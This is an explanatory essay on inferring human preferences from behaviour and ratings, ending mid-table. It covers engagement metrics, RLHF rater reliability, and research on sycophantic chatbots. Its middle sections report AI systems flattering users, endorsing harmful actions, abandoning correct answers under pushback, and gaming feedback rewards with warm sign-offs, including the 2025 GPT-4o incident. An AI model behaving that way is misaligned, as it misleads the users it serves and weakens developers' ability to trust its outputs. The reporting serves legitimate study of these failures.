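Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the flatmate's problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and all of her biases. Her policy π is a complete list of what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour if

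p(R) = π.

For any reward function and any policy, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof is short, because one can always choose a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it receives.

Watching Dana for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows her whole policy and can predict everything she will do. If she put a lock on the fridge, most people would take it as evidence that she is a dieter. But someone convinced that Dana always chooses what she disvalues could say that she hates locks, and someone convinced that she is rational could say that she enjoys both cake and locks.

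A wrong guess can lead to a bad result. A policy's regret under a reward function is the gap between the best possible result and the policy's result. Using a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever an assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst possible regret. Suppose buying cake and not buying it could each be worth anything from −1 to 1. The worst possible regret is then 2. If the flatmate tosses a coin, his expected regret is at most 1, and no other strategy guarantees less.

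Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. The contrary chooser looks like the kind of far-fetched account that this should rule out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Three absurd pairs turn out to be very simple:

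- a planner that produces π regardless of the reward, with a reward of 0 for everything;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.

On these accounts, Dana wants nothing, wants exactly what she does, or dislikes exactly what she does. Each account can be written as a program only slightly longer than the shortest description of her behaviour. No planner and reward function that fit her behaviour can be much shorter than that description, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour.

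Simplicity also fails to separate a sensible account from its opposite. For any planner p, define a reversed planner −p that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Whatever the right account of Dana is, an account with all her values reversed fits her behaviour equally well, and its program is only a couple of minus signs longer. For example, reversing the account in which she loves cake and chooses rationally gives the one in which she hates cake and chooses contrary to her values.

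A realistic account is probably much longer than the absurd ones, since it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is and when it operates. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but do not prove it. They concede that complexity depends on the programming language, and that someone could contrive a language in which the realistic account has the shortest program.

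People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that no one can derive these from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

There is still hope for the inference despite this result, because one modest assumption can rule out many interpretations. If the flatmate assumes that what Dana says over breakfast is usually what she wants, he can dismiss the contrary chooser. Regnault also needed an assumption when he compared thermometers, which was that a body has only one temperature at a time. Chemists with rival theories of heat could all accept that, but people who agree about everything Dana does may still disagree about whether her wishes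 at breakfast count for more than her wishes at midnight.

### Wanting things that no log records

Dana's behaviour would not reveal everything she wants, even if her flatmate knew that she was perfectly rational. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI researcher John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but none of the pictures show it, so she ranks that world as highly as a similar one without the genocide. If a few pictures show news reports of mass graves and she ranks those low, the AI may learn only that she wants killings kept out of the news.

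People mostly value things that they infer rather than observe, such as whether a friend is happy or only smiling. These things are latent variables in a person's model of the world, like ability in the Rasch model. A rational person acts on her estimates of them, so her choices don't show whether the estimates are right. Her choices also don't show how she values things that they never affect, such as whether a stranger she will never meet is happy.

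Some latent variables match nothing in the world. If someone wants ghosts to be happy, an AI that adopts her model of the world will make bad predictions, while an AI that keeps its own model will have no variable for ghosts. The pointers problem, as Wentworth calls it, is to find what in the world, if anything, corresponds to a person's latent variables. It can sometimes be solved. A doctor in the 1780s who wanted what Priestley called "dephlogisticated air" for a patient would have been well served by a flask of oxygen, even though phlogiston does not exist. Wentworth's own example is trees, which form a pattern so regular that even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise it.

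The same problem affects recommender systems. Suppose a man watches a 40-second video of a dog being rescued from a river, and he keeps watching because he is glad the dog is safe. The platform logs the video's ID and the 40 seconds. If the film-makers threw the dog in themselves, the log is the same, and the platform will offer him more staged rescues. Counting likes instead of seconds would not help, because he would have clicked "like" too.

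### When more engagement means less benefit

Kleinberg and colleagues ask how badly revealed preference can mislead a platform that wants to benefit its users. They model the user as two decision-makers, an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2" that plans ahead. The user views a stream of items, such as posts or videos. Whenever an item appeals to system 1, the user goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay.

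The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- W is what system 2 could have gained elsewhere in the time an item takes.
- q is the probability that system 2 is still interested after each item.
- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

A session has two phases. The user always views a first item, views a second with interest with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on, so the first phase lasts on average

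1 + q + q² + … = 1 / (1 − q) items.

System 2 has then had enough, but the user leaves only when system 1 lets go. The chance of viewing one further item is p, of viewing two is p², and so on, which adds

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p) items.

Each item in the first phase gives system 2 a net benefit of v − W. Each item in the second phase gives it nothing and costs it W. The expected length of the session, T, and the expected net benefit, S, are therefore

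T = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

S = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

Combining the two equations gives a simpler expression for the benefit:

S = v / (1 − q) − WT.

The first term is the total value the user gets from the session, and the second is what she gives up by staying. A change that lengthens sessions therefore makes her worse off if it raises the total value by less than W per extra item. If only p increases, the total value does not rise, and she loses W for each extra item.

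The table shows some examples with W = 1.

| Content | p | q | v | Items viewed (T) | Net benefit (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 4/5 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| More moreish | 1/2 | 4/5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 4/5 | 4/5 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Padded | 0 | 9/10 | 1.4 | 10 | 4 |

The second and third rows have the same average session length, but the user gains in one and loses in the other. A platform that records only session length can't distinguish the two cases. If it keeps making its content more moreish, the average session reaches 10 items at p = 5/6, where the net benefit is 0. Beyond that point the user, deciding with system 2, expects a visit to do more harm than good and stops coming, so engagement drops to zero. Engineers who equate engagement with benefit would not expect their most engaged users to quit.

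Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial content for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer but be worth less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement gives users nearly the greatest possible benefit.

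A small survey asking users how worthwhile their last session was could help a platform find out whether its content is more like chips or salad. In the model, if p is greater than q, the expected benefit falls with session length once sessions are long enough, and if q is greater than p, it eventually rises. The platform could therefore compare the answers for long and short sessions. Aiming only to eliminate unwanted viewing would be a mistake, because the platform would also meet that aim if users never visited.

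Kleinberg and colleagues state that they treat system 2's preferences as the person's "actual" ones. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since the user's behaviour fits equally well with the view that system 1's preferences reflect what she enjoys and system 2's reflect snobbery. That view may be right for someone who plans to watch educational documentaries but happily watches football instead. Kleinberg and colleagues' assumption is more plausible for people who regret their evenings online. The equations are valid either way, but S measures the user's benefit only if that assumption is true.

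### Comparing Twitter's ranking with what users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether engagement and stated preference diverge on Twitter, now called X. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or spend at least two minutes on it. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who gave 1,730 responses between them. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, hiding them from the user while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed.

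Each participant then saw both sets mixed together in random order and answered questions about every tweet. The questions covered the author's and reader's emotions and, for political tweets, whether the tweet was hostile to people on the left or right. For each tweet, participants also answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted to be shown similar tweets.

The table gives the average effect of Twitter's ranking compared with the chronological timeline, in standard deviations. The standard deviation here measures how much users' average answers varied for the chronological timeline. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

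| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the political side opposite the tweet's own | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The share of tweets that attacked the opposite political side rose from about 8.5 to 11.6 per cent. These included attacks on the reader's own side as well as on the reader's opponents. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so their revealed preference was for the tweets it chose. But when asked, users said they barely preferred those tweets overall, and they preferred the political tweets in the chronological timeline.

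The researchers then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This timeline was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the participant's political opponents, and almost all of the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's timeline.

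Asking people what they want thus also relies on a theory, which is that a "yes" expresses a considered preference and that the best timeline contains the tweets with the most favourable answers. Someone might say yes to every tweet that flatters her party and still think it would be bad for her to read nothing else. The survey had no questions about whole timelines, so she could not have reported this. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply and readers saw no more of their own side than before. That rule adds the researchers' own judgement that hostility is bad for readers or for society.

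The study has other limits. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated each tweet deliberately instead of scrolling past. The timeline built from stated preferences could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter's algorithm had picked. A larger pool might have let it include some civil tweets from political opponents. The study also measured reactions to single tweets, not lasting changes in attitude. A separate experiment that changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months found no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents.

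Facebook had tried training on survey answers several years earlier. According to Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics*, the company asked a panel of thousands of people which content they found most meaningful, and used a model that predicted "meaningful interactions" to help rank the news feed from 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said these interactions were good for well-being, citing research on the benefits of contact with people we care about. A related change to Facebook's video product cut the time people spent on the site by about 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day, so Facebook was no longer simply maximising engagement. But it published no evaluation of whether anyone's well-being improved, and did not ask its users whether "meaningful" was the right thing to measure.

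### Thumbs-up as a reward

Chatbots have brought a new kind of behavioural record, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that a user can click under a reply. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. Users soon noticed that the chatbot had become sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with them too readily. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions, and on 28 April it started to restore the previous version.

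OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mixture of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

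A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives the frank reply 0.3 and the flattering one 0.7. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the totals are

frank: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.3w = 0.8 − 0.5w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.7w = 0.6 + 0.1w.

Training favours the frank reply when w is below one third and the flattering reply when w is above one third. Neither signal's rating of either reply changes with w.

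OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its automatic evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also gave the model to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who had the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted its numbers over their impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

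The user test was a weak check on the training signal because both relied on the same assumption, that people approve of replies that are good for them. Pouillet's six alcohol thermometers agreed with each other for a similar reason. The expert testers judged the model by different standards, so their judgment was a more independent check, although a vaguer one. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before releases and block a release on qualitative evidence even when the numbers look good.

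In its earlier statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI still considers the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That is plausible for a reply with broken code, which the user can run, but less so for advice about a quarrel, where the user is one of the parties and hears only one side.

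*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta deliberately used a similar signal, the heart emoji that people can add to its chatbot's replies, and measured the side effects. Only about 0.1 per cent of replies get a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave them more often on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They trained a reward model to predict hearts, and across ten versions of the chatbot its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often users gave them. This is strong evidence that the reward model predicts hearts. The evidence that hearts indicate satisfaction is much weaker, because it assumes that people return to what satisfies them, when they may also return to things that don't.

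Han and colleagues then trained two chatbots with this reward added to rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, users gave hearts 9.7 per cent more often to the chatbot with a small weight on hearts, and 28 per cent more often to the one with a larger weight. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. The reward model sometimes penalised refusals even when refusing was right, because users seldom give hearts to refusals. Too much training on hearts also made the chatbot close its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often give a heart to end a conversation on a warm note.

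### Evidence from 2026

Controlled experiments have since tested whether people approve of flattery that harms their judgement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or other harms. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*, participants still rated the sycophantic chatbots as higher in quality and trusted them more. Training a model on those ratings would therefore reward the sycophancy that caused the harm.

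Sycophancy can also come from training on example replies, not only from user feedback. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped a correct answer when a user objected, but every version with later training did so. That later training includes both imitating example replies and learning from preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates the effects of the two in a small open model, SmolLM3. Training on example replies raised the share of its responses to open-ended questions that validated the user from 19 to 81 per cent, and the share was 76 per cent after preference training.

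Preference training can still increase sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that it does so when flattering replies are over-represented among the highest-scoring replies. Whether they are over-represented depends on the model and on the people giving feedback, so SmolLM3 is a poor guide to GPT-4o. OpenAI's explanation is also uncertain, since the company called it an early assessment and did not report how much the thumbs data alone had increased sycophancy.

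In the largest study of real conversations, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automatic classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received thumbs-up more often than average. A model trained to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies did not reliably give lower scores to replies that carried these risks.

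Sharma and colleagues offer two interpretations. Users may approve in the moment of replies that they would reject on reflection, or they may want to hand over some of their decisions. The thumbs-up data fit both, as Dana's cake fits both the cake-lover and the dieter. A number of users sent messages to partners or relatives that Claude had drafted, then came back to say that they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Regret is an incomplete check because the classifiers saw one conversation at a time and could detect it only if the user expressed it there. Users may also feel no regret. Most of those who had adopted a conspiracy theory with the chatbot's encouragement and acted on it still believed it, and would presumably have given the conversation another thumbs-up.

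## Human ratings and reward models as instruments

Users give a thumbs up or down only when they choose to, so developers also pay people to compare a chatbot's replies, and train the chatbot on the results. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three stages. First, a developer trains a language model on example replies. Raters then compare pairs of its replies to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model that can score any reply. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting version.

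RLHF is also a measurement procedure. A rater's choice of reply A supports the conclusion that reply A is more helpful only if she understood the question as the developer meant it and had an opinion about which reply was more helpful. A reward model trained on these choices then scores replies that nobody has compared, and the final stage trains the language model to produce replies with higher scores.

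### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each reply has a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent. The formula has the same shape as the Rasch model for test questions, with reply B's score in place of the question's difficulty. If 75 per cent of raters prefer A, the odds are 3 to 1, and the gap between the scores is

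r_A − r_B = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

Training finds this gap by minimising a loss. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss for each comparison as ln(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)). With a gap of 1.10 in A's favour, the loss is 0.29 when a rater chose A and 1.39 when a rater chose B, which averages 0.56 if three quarters chose A. The average would be higher with a gap of 0 (0.69) or 2 (0.63).

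The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every reply to a prompt has a single score, the same for all raters at all times, and that only the difference between two scores affects the choice. If A beats B 75 per cent of the time and B beats C 75 per cent of the time, the gaps between their scores add up to 2 ln 3, so the model predicts that A beats C 90 per cent of the time. Data can contradict the model's assumptions. Suppose that a third of the raters rank the replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. No set of scores can reproduce this, and the best fit gives all three replies the same score, as it would if the raters had no preferences.

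The formula also does not account for how strongly raters feel. Suppose three of four raters find reply A slightly friendlier, while the fourth notices that A recommends a dangerous dose of medicine. The gap is 1.10 in A's favour. It would also be 1.10 if the three were alarmed by a dangerous dose in B and the fourth just liked B's tone. When every rater prefers the reply without a spelling mistake, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so a trivial difference can produce a larger gap than a serious one. Michell's objection to the Rasch model applies here too, because the distances between scores come from how often people disagree and from the shape of the assumed curve.

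Quite different groups of raters can produce the same gap.

| How the raters behave | Share of choices for A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Three quarters always choose A and one quarter always choose B | 75% | 1.10 |
| Every rater chooses A three times out of four | 75% | 1.10 |
| Half always choose A and half choose at random | 75% | 1.10 |

The size of the gap matters because the last stage of training uses it. If that stage finds the best possible trade-off between score and penalty, it multiplies the language model's original odds of writing A rather than B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.5, a gap of 1.10 multiplies those odds by nine, so the count of votes behind the gap helps determine how strongly training shifts the model toward A.

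Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that one rater may have different preferences in different states. For example, suppose a rested rater's choices imply a gap of 2 in favour of a candid reply over a soothing one, while the choices of a rater strained by hours of distressing material imply a gap of −1. If half the comparisons come from each state, the candid reply wins 57 per cent of them and the fitted gap is 0.30, which describes neither state. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions will not change this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have proposed an audit but have not yet shown that strain shifts raters' preferences in this way.

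A single score can also hide which qualities produced it. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a reward model's scores for two answers to a question about mitochondria. A short, correct answer scored 1.23 and a long, wrong one scored −0.92. These numbers alone don't show whether the model penalised the error or the length.

To find out what information reward models contain, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, one for each of six qualities, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity. The classifiers trained on one reward model, UltraRM-13B, told coherent replies from incoherent ones with 91 per cent accuracy, but harmless replies from harmful ones with only 54.5 per cent. An accurate classifier shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model's score depends on it.

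### Ratings with no preference behind them

A fitted score is only as good as the answers it is fitted to. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that AI researchers have worked hard on combining raters' answers but have seldom asked whether those answers express preferences at all. They draw on survey research. The political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when people answered the same political question months apart, their answers on several issues were almost unrelated. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. Psychologists have also found that people often form a preference only when asked, so a treatment attracts more support when it is described as having a "90% survival rate" than when it is described as having a "10% mortality rate".

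Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four types. The examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies.

| Type of response | What lies behind it | One rater's scores for the same reply | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a wish to complete the task | 10, 50 and 100 for a polite answer to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
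| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Inattention or a misunderstanding of the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words | Repair the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps one still forming | 63 and 85 for agreeing with a user's judgement of people who lead insurrections | Use it for training |

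Four tests help to distinguish non-attitudes, constructed preferences and shortcuts. A rater can score the same item on two occasions, score two wordings of the same item, or compare the same pair of replies in both orders. The fourth test compares her answers to different items that involve the same value. If her score changes when the item is repeated, that suggests a non-attitude. If it changes with the wording, that suggests a constructed preference. Sensitivity to order suggests that she is taking shortcuts. Repeating items is the cheapest test, and it is affordable. If 10,000 ratings cost $5,000, repeating 5 per cent of them adds $250.

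In PRISM, the researchers found 136 cases in which a rater's scores for nearly identical prompts differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In more than half of these, the chatbot's replies were different, so different scores might have been reasonable. In the remaining 44, the prompt, reply and model were all the same, yet the scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

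The 44 cases show that people sometimes give very different scores to the same thing, but not how often, because the researchers examined only inconsistent pairs. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the item, so it is unsurprising that all 18 cases involving greetings and thanks were classified as non-attitudes. The results also fit poorly with the paper's larger claim that the problem is worst for judgements about values, since only 4 of the 44 cases involved value-laden questions and none of those was a non-attitude.

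### How wording and filtering change judgements of harm

The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The example of 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle, and the example of 100 was a request for help trafficking children. Most of the prompts were borderline because the dataset is meant for studying disagreement.

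Ghafouri and colleagues searched these prompts for pairs with similar meanings and found seven. They judged three of the pairs equivalent, and on these, 16.7 per cent of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. Two prompts asked, in different technical language, for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and one rater gave the first 100 and the second 0. These two prompts may not really be equivalent, since raters gave the first 80 on average and the second 65, and someone might reasonably think that ignoring alarms is worse than adjusting boron levels. In each of the other four pairs, a single researcher judged one prompt clearly worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of cruelty to an animal. About 8 per cent of paired scores reversed this order by more than 15 points.

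The paper's most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points. The researchers calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings.

A ratio near 1 means that a rater's ratings within a theme vary as much as a random selection of her ratings. Raters with below-median inconsistency gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher, on average, than raters above the median. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

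The 13 points are therefore the gap between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, 6.6 points. To count reversals, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a rating above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11 per cent), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The two counts add up to 28, or about 18.7 per cent, which may be where the headline figure comes from, but removing the less consistent raters would reverse only the 17. Borderline prompts also change sides more easily than ordinary ones.

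The ratio is a questionable measure of inconsistency because Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the prompts were. A rater who gives 10 to a question about how burglars choose houses and 95 to a request for help with a burglary has a wide spread within one theme, but she is distinguishing well between the prompts. Someone who gives 90 to anything that mentions burglary will have a lower ratio and a higher average. This could explain some of the link between consistency and severity. Even so, a developer who filters raters by this ratio would also be choosing a stricter standard of harm. A developer also could not easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance, since age, politics, education and the other recorded traits hardly predicted inconsistency.

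### What unstable choices can still tell a developer

Economists and psychologists have long worked with choices that vary between occasions. If a rater chooses A over B in 75 per cent of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model represents as a modest gap between the scores of A and B. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such choices can be defensible.

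Pure guessing by some raters shrinks the gap between two scores but doesn't change which is higher. Suppose that 90 per cent of the raters who have an opinion prefer A, which implies a gap of 2.20. If half of all raters choose at random, A's share falls to 70 per cent and the gap to 0.85. The shrinkage matters mainly when the score is weighed against other rewards, or when a developer compares the sizes of different gaps.

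Rater errors that depend on the content of the replies are more serious than those that don't. A rater who always picks the reply on the left adds only noise if the software places the replies at random. Random placement can't cancel the bias of a rater who reacts to alarming words or a confident tone, because the rater reacts the same way wherever the reply appears. The reward model will learn to raise or lower the score for these features, and a language model trained against that score can then exploit the error.

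Ghafouri and colleagues concede that no one has yet shown whether filtering or reweighting raters by their diagnostics produces a better reward model. There is still a strong case for testing raters with a small share of repeated and reworded items, because the tests add little work and a developer who has never repeated an item cannot tell which row of the earlier table describes the raters.

### Consistent raters who answer different questions

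Ratings can pass all of these tests and still measure the wrong thing. One rater may understand "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as practical. Each will give the same answer next week, or when the question is reworded, because each consistently judges a different construct. Such ratings lack what psychometricians call measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same construct in the same way across groups of people.

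Suppose reply A is thorough and reply B is comforting. Two thirds of the raters take "helpful" to mean informative and choose A, and the rest take it to mean supportive and choose B. The fitted reward gap is ln 2, or 0.69, in A's favour. If the developer hires a new team with the proportions reversed, the gap becomes −0.69, even though neither the replies nor any rater's interpretation of "helpful" has changed.

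How to respond depends on why raters disagree. If they understand the question the same way but want different things, a developer might train a chatbot that adapts to each user. If they interpret the question differently, personalising the reward model would preserve the confusion, and the developer should rewrite the question. To tell which is happening, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria and using differential item functioning, a statistical method that looks for items that people from different groups answer differently even when they are alike on the trait being measured.

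In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues told raters to place prompts between two examples according to their own values and judgement. Ratings varied widely for a prompt asking which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. One rater might have scored the danger of the information and another the likely distress of the person asking. Across the study, people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, and more educated, male or liberal raters gave lower ones. Li and colleagues treat such patterns as evidence of different values, but different readings of "harm" could produce the same patterns, and the ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

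### Whether learning from data removes theory

A developer might answer that nobody needs to define "helpful", because the reward model learns what it means from thousands of choices. This is a version of what the philosopher Mel Andrews calls the "theory-free ideal", by analogy with the value-free ideal. The ideal is that science should rely on data and reduce or eliminate theoretical input. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) finds it in a report by the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute that describes the standard use of machine learning as finding patterns "without taking into account anything about where the data came from".

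Andrews accepts a more modest principle, that researchers shouldn't use theory to settle in advance the question they are studying. But any inference from observed cases to new ones needs background assumptions. Suppose a rater has compared three pairs of replies and chosen the longer one each time. The rule "she prefers longer replies" fits her choices, but "she prefers longer replies except in the fourth pair" fits them equally well. Similarly, the no-free-lunch theorems in learning theory show that no learning method predicts unseen cases better than any other when averaged over all possible patterns, each counted equally. A method succeeds only when its built-in assumptions suit the patterns that actually occur.

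Data also contain theory, since someone has decided what to record, in which categories and at what level of detail. Andrews's example of success is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its designers relied heavily on biology. They gave it the known structures of similar proteins, as well as related sequences, because parts of a protein that touch tend to change together.

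One could object that the assumptions behind learning are often too general to count as a theory of anything in particular. In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) defend a position between the two sides. By "theory" they mean the knowledge of a scientific field, such as immunology. They call the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters "theory-indifferent" because it does not require such knowledge and can be the same whether the network predicts cancer risks or financial risks. But they also describe a "theory-infection", in which this knowledge passes into the trained model because people used it to curate the data.

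Termine and colleagues wrote about the natural and life sciences, but their distinction seems to fit reward models well. The arithmetic that reduces the loss is the same whether raters judged helpfulness or handwriting, but the instructions, the choice of raters and the selection of prompts all bring assumptions about helpfulness into the data. The Bradley–Terry model assumes more than the general-purpose losses in their examples, because it is a claim about how people choose. Learning from data moves the theory from an explicit definition to places where fewer people will look for it.

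*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that human theory enters every stage of explaining what a trained model has learned, from stating the problem to interpreting the result. For example, people had chosen and labelled the six qualities in the study of mitochondria answers and other replies, including "correctness" and "verbosity", before anyone looked for them inside a reward model.

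### Measurement stability

Even if two learned models predict the same data equally well, they may not measure the same quantity. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, proposes a requirement she calls measurement stability. Take all the models that a training procedure might reasonably have produced, for example with new data or a different set of sensors. The measurement is stable if any two of them, m₁ and m₂, give nearly the same value for the same observation o in any context c where the quantity keeps its meaning:

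m₁(o, c) ≈ m₂(o, c).

Testing for stability requires more than one model, much as Regnault tested whether thermometers of one type agreed with one another. Robustness is a different property, the degree to which one model's output stays the same when someone disturbs its input.

Žliobaitė tested the idea on records from an air-quality station. She trained two linear models to infer the temperature from partly different sets of sensors and tested them on a later period. The models had similar average errors and about equally reliable stated uncertainties, and their errors grew in the same way when she added noise to the inputs. Either model was usable by the usual standards, but the difference between their readings changed systematically with the true temperature.

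A made-up example shows how this can happen.

| True temperature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 5° | 6° | 4° |
| 25° | 24° | 26° |

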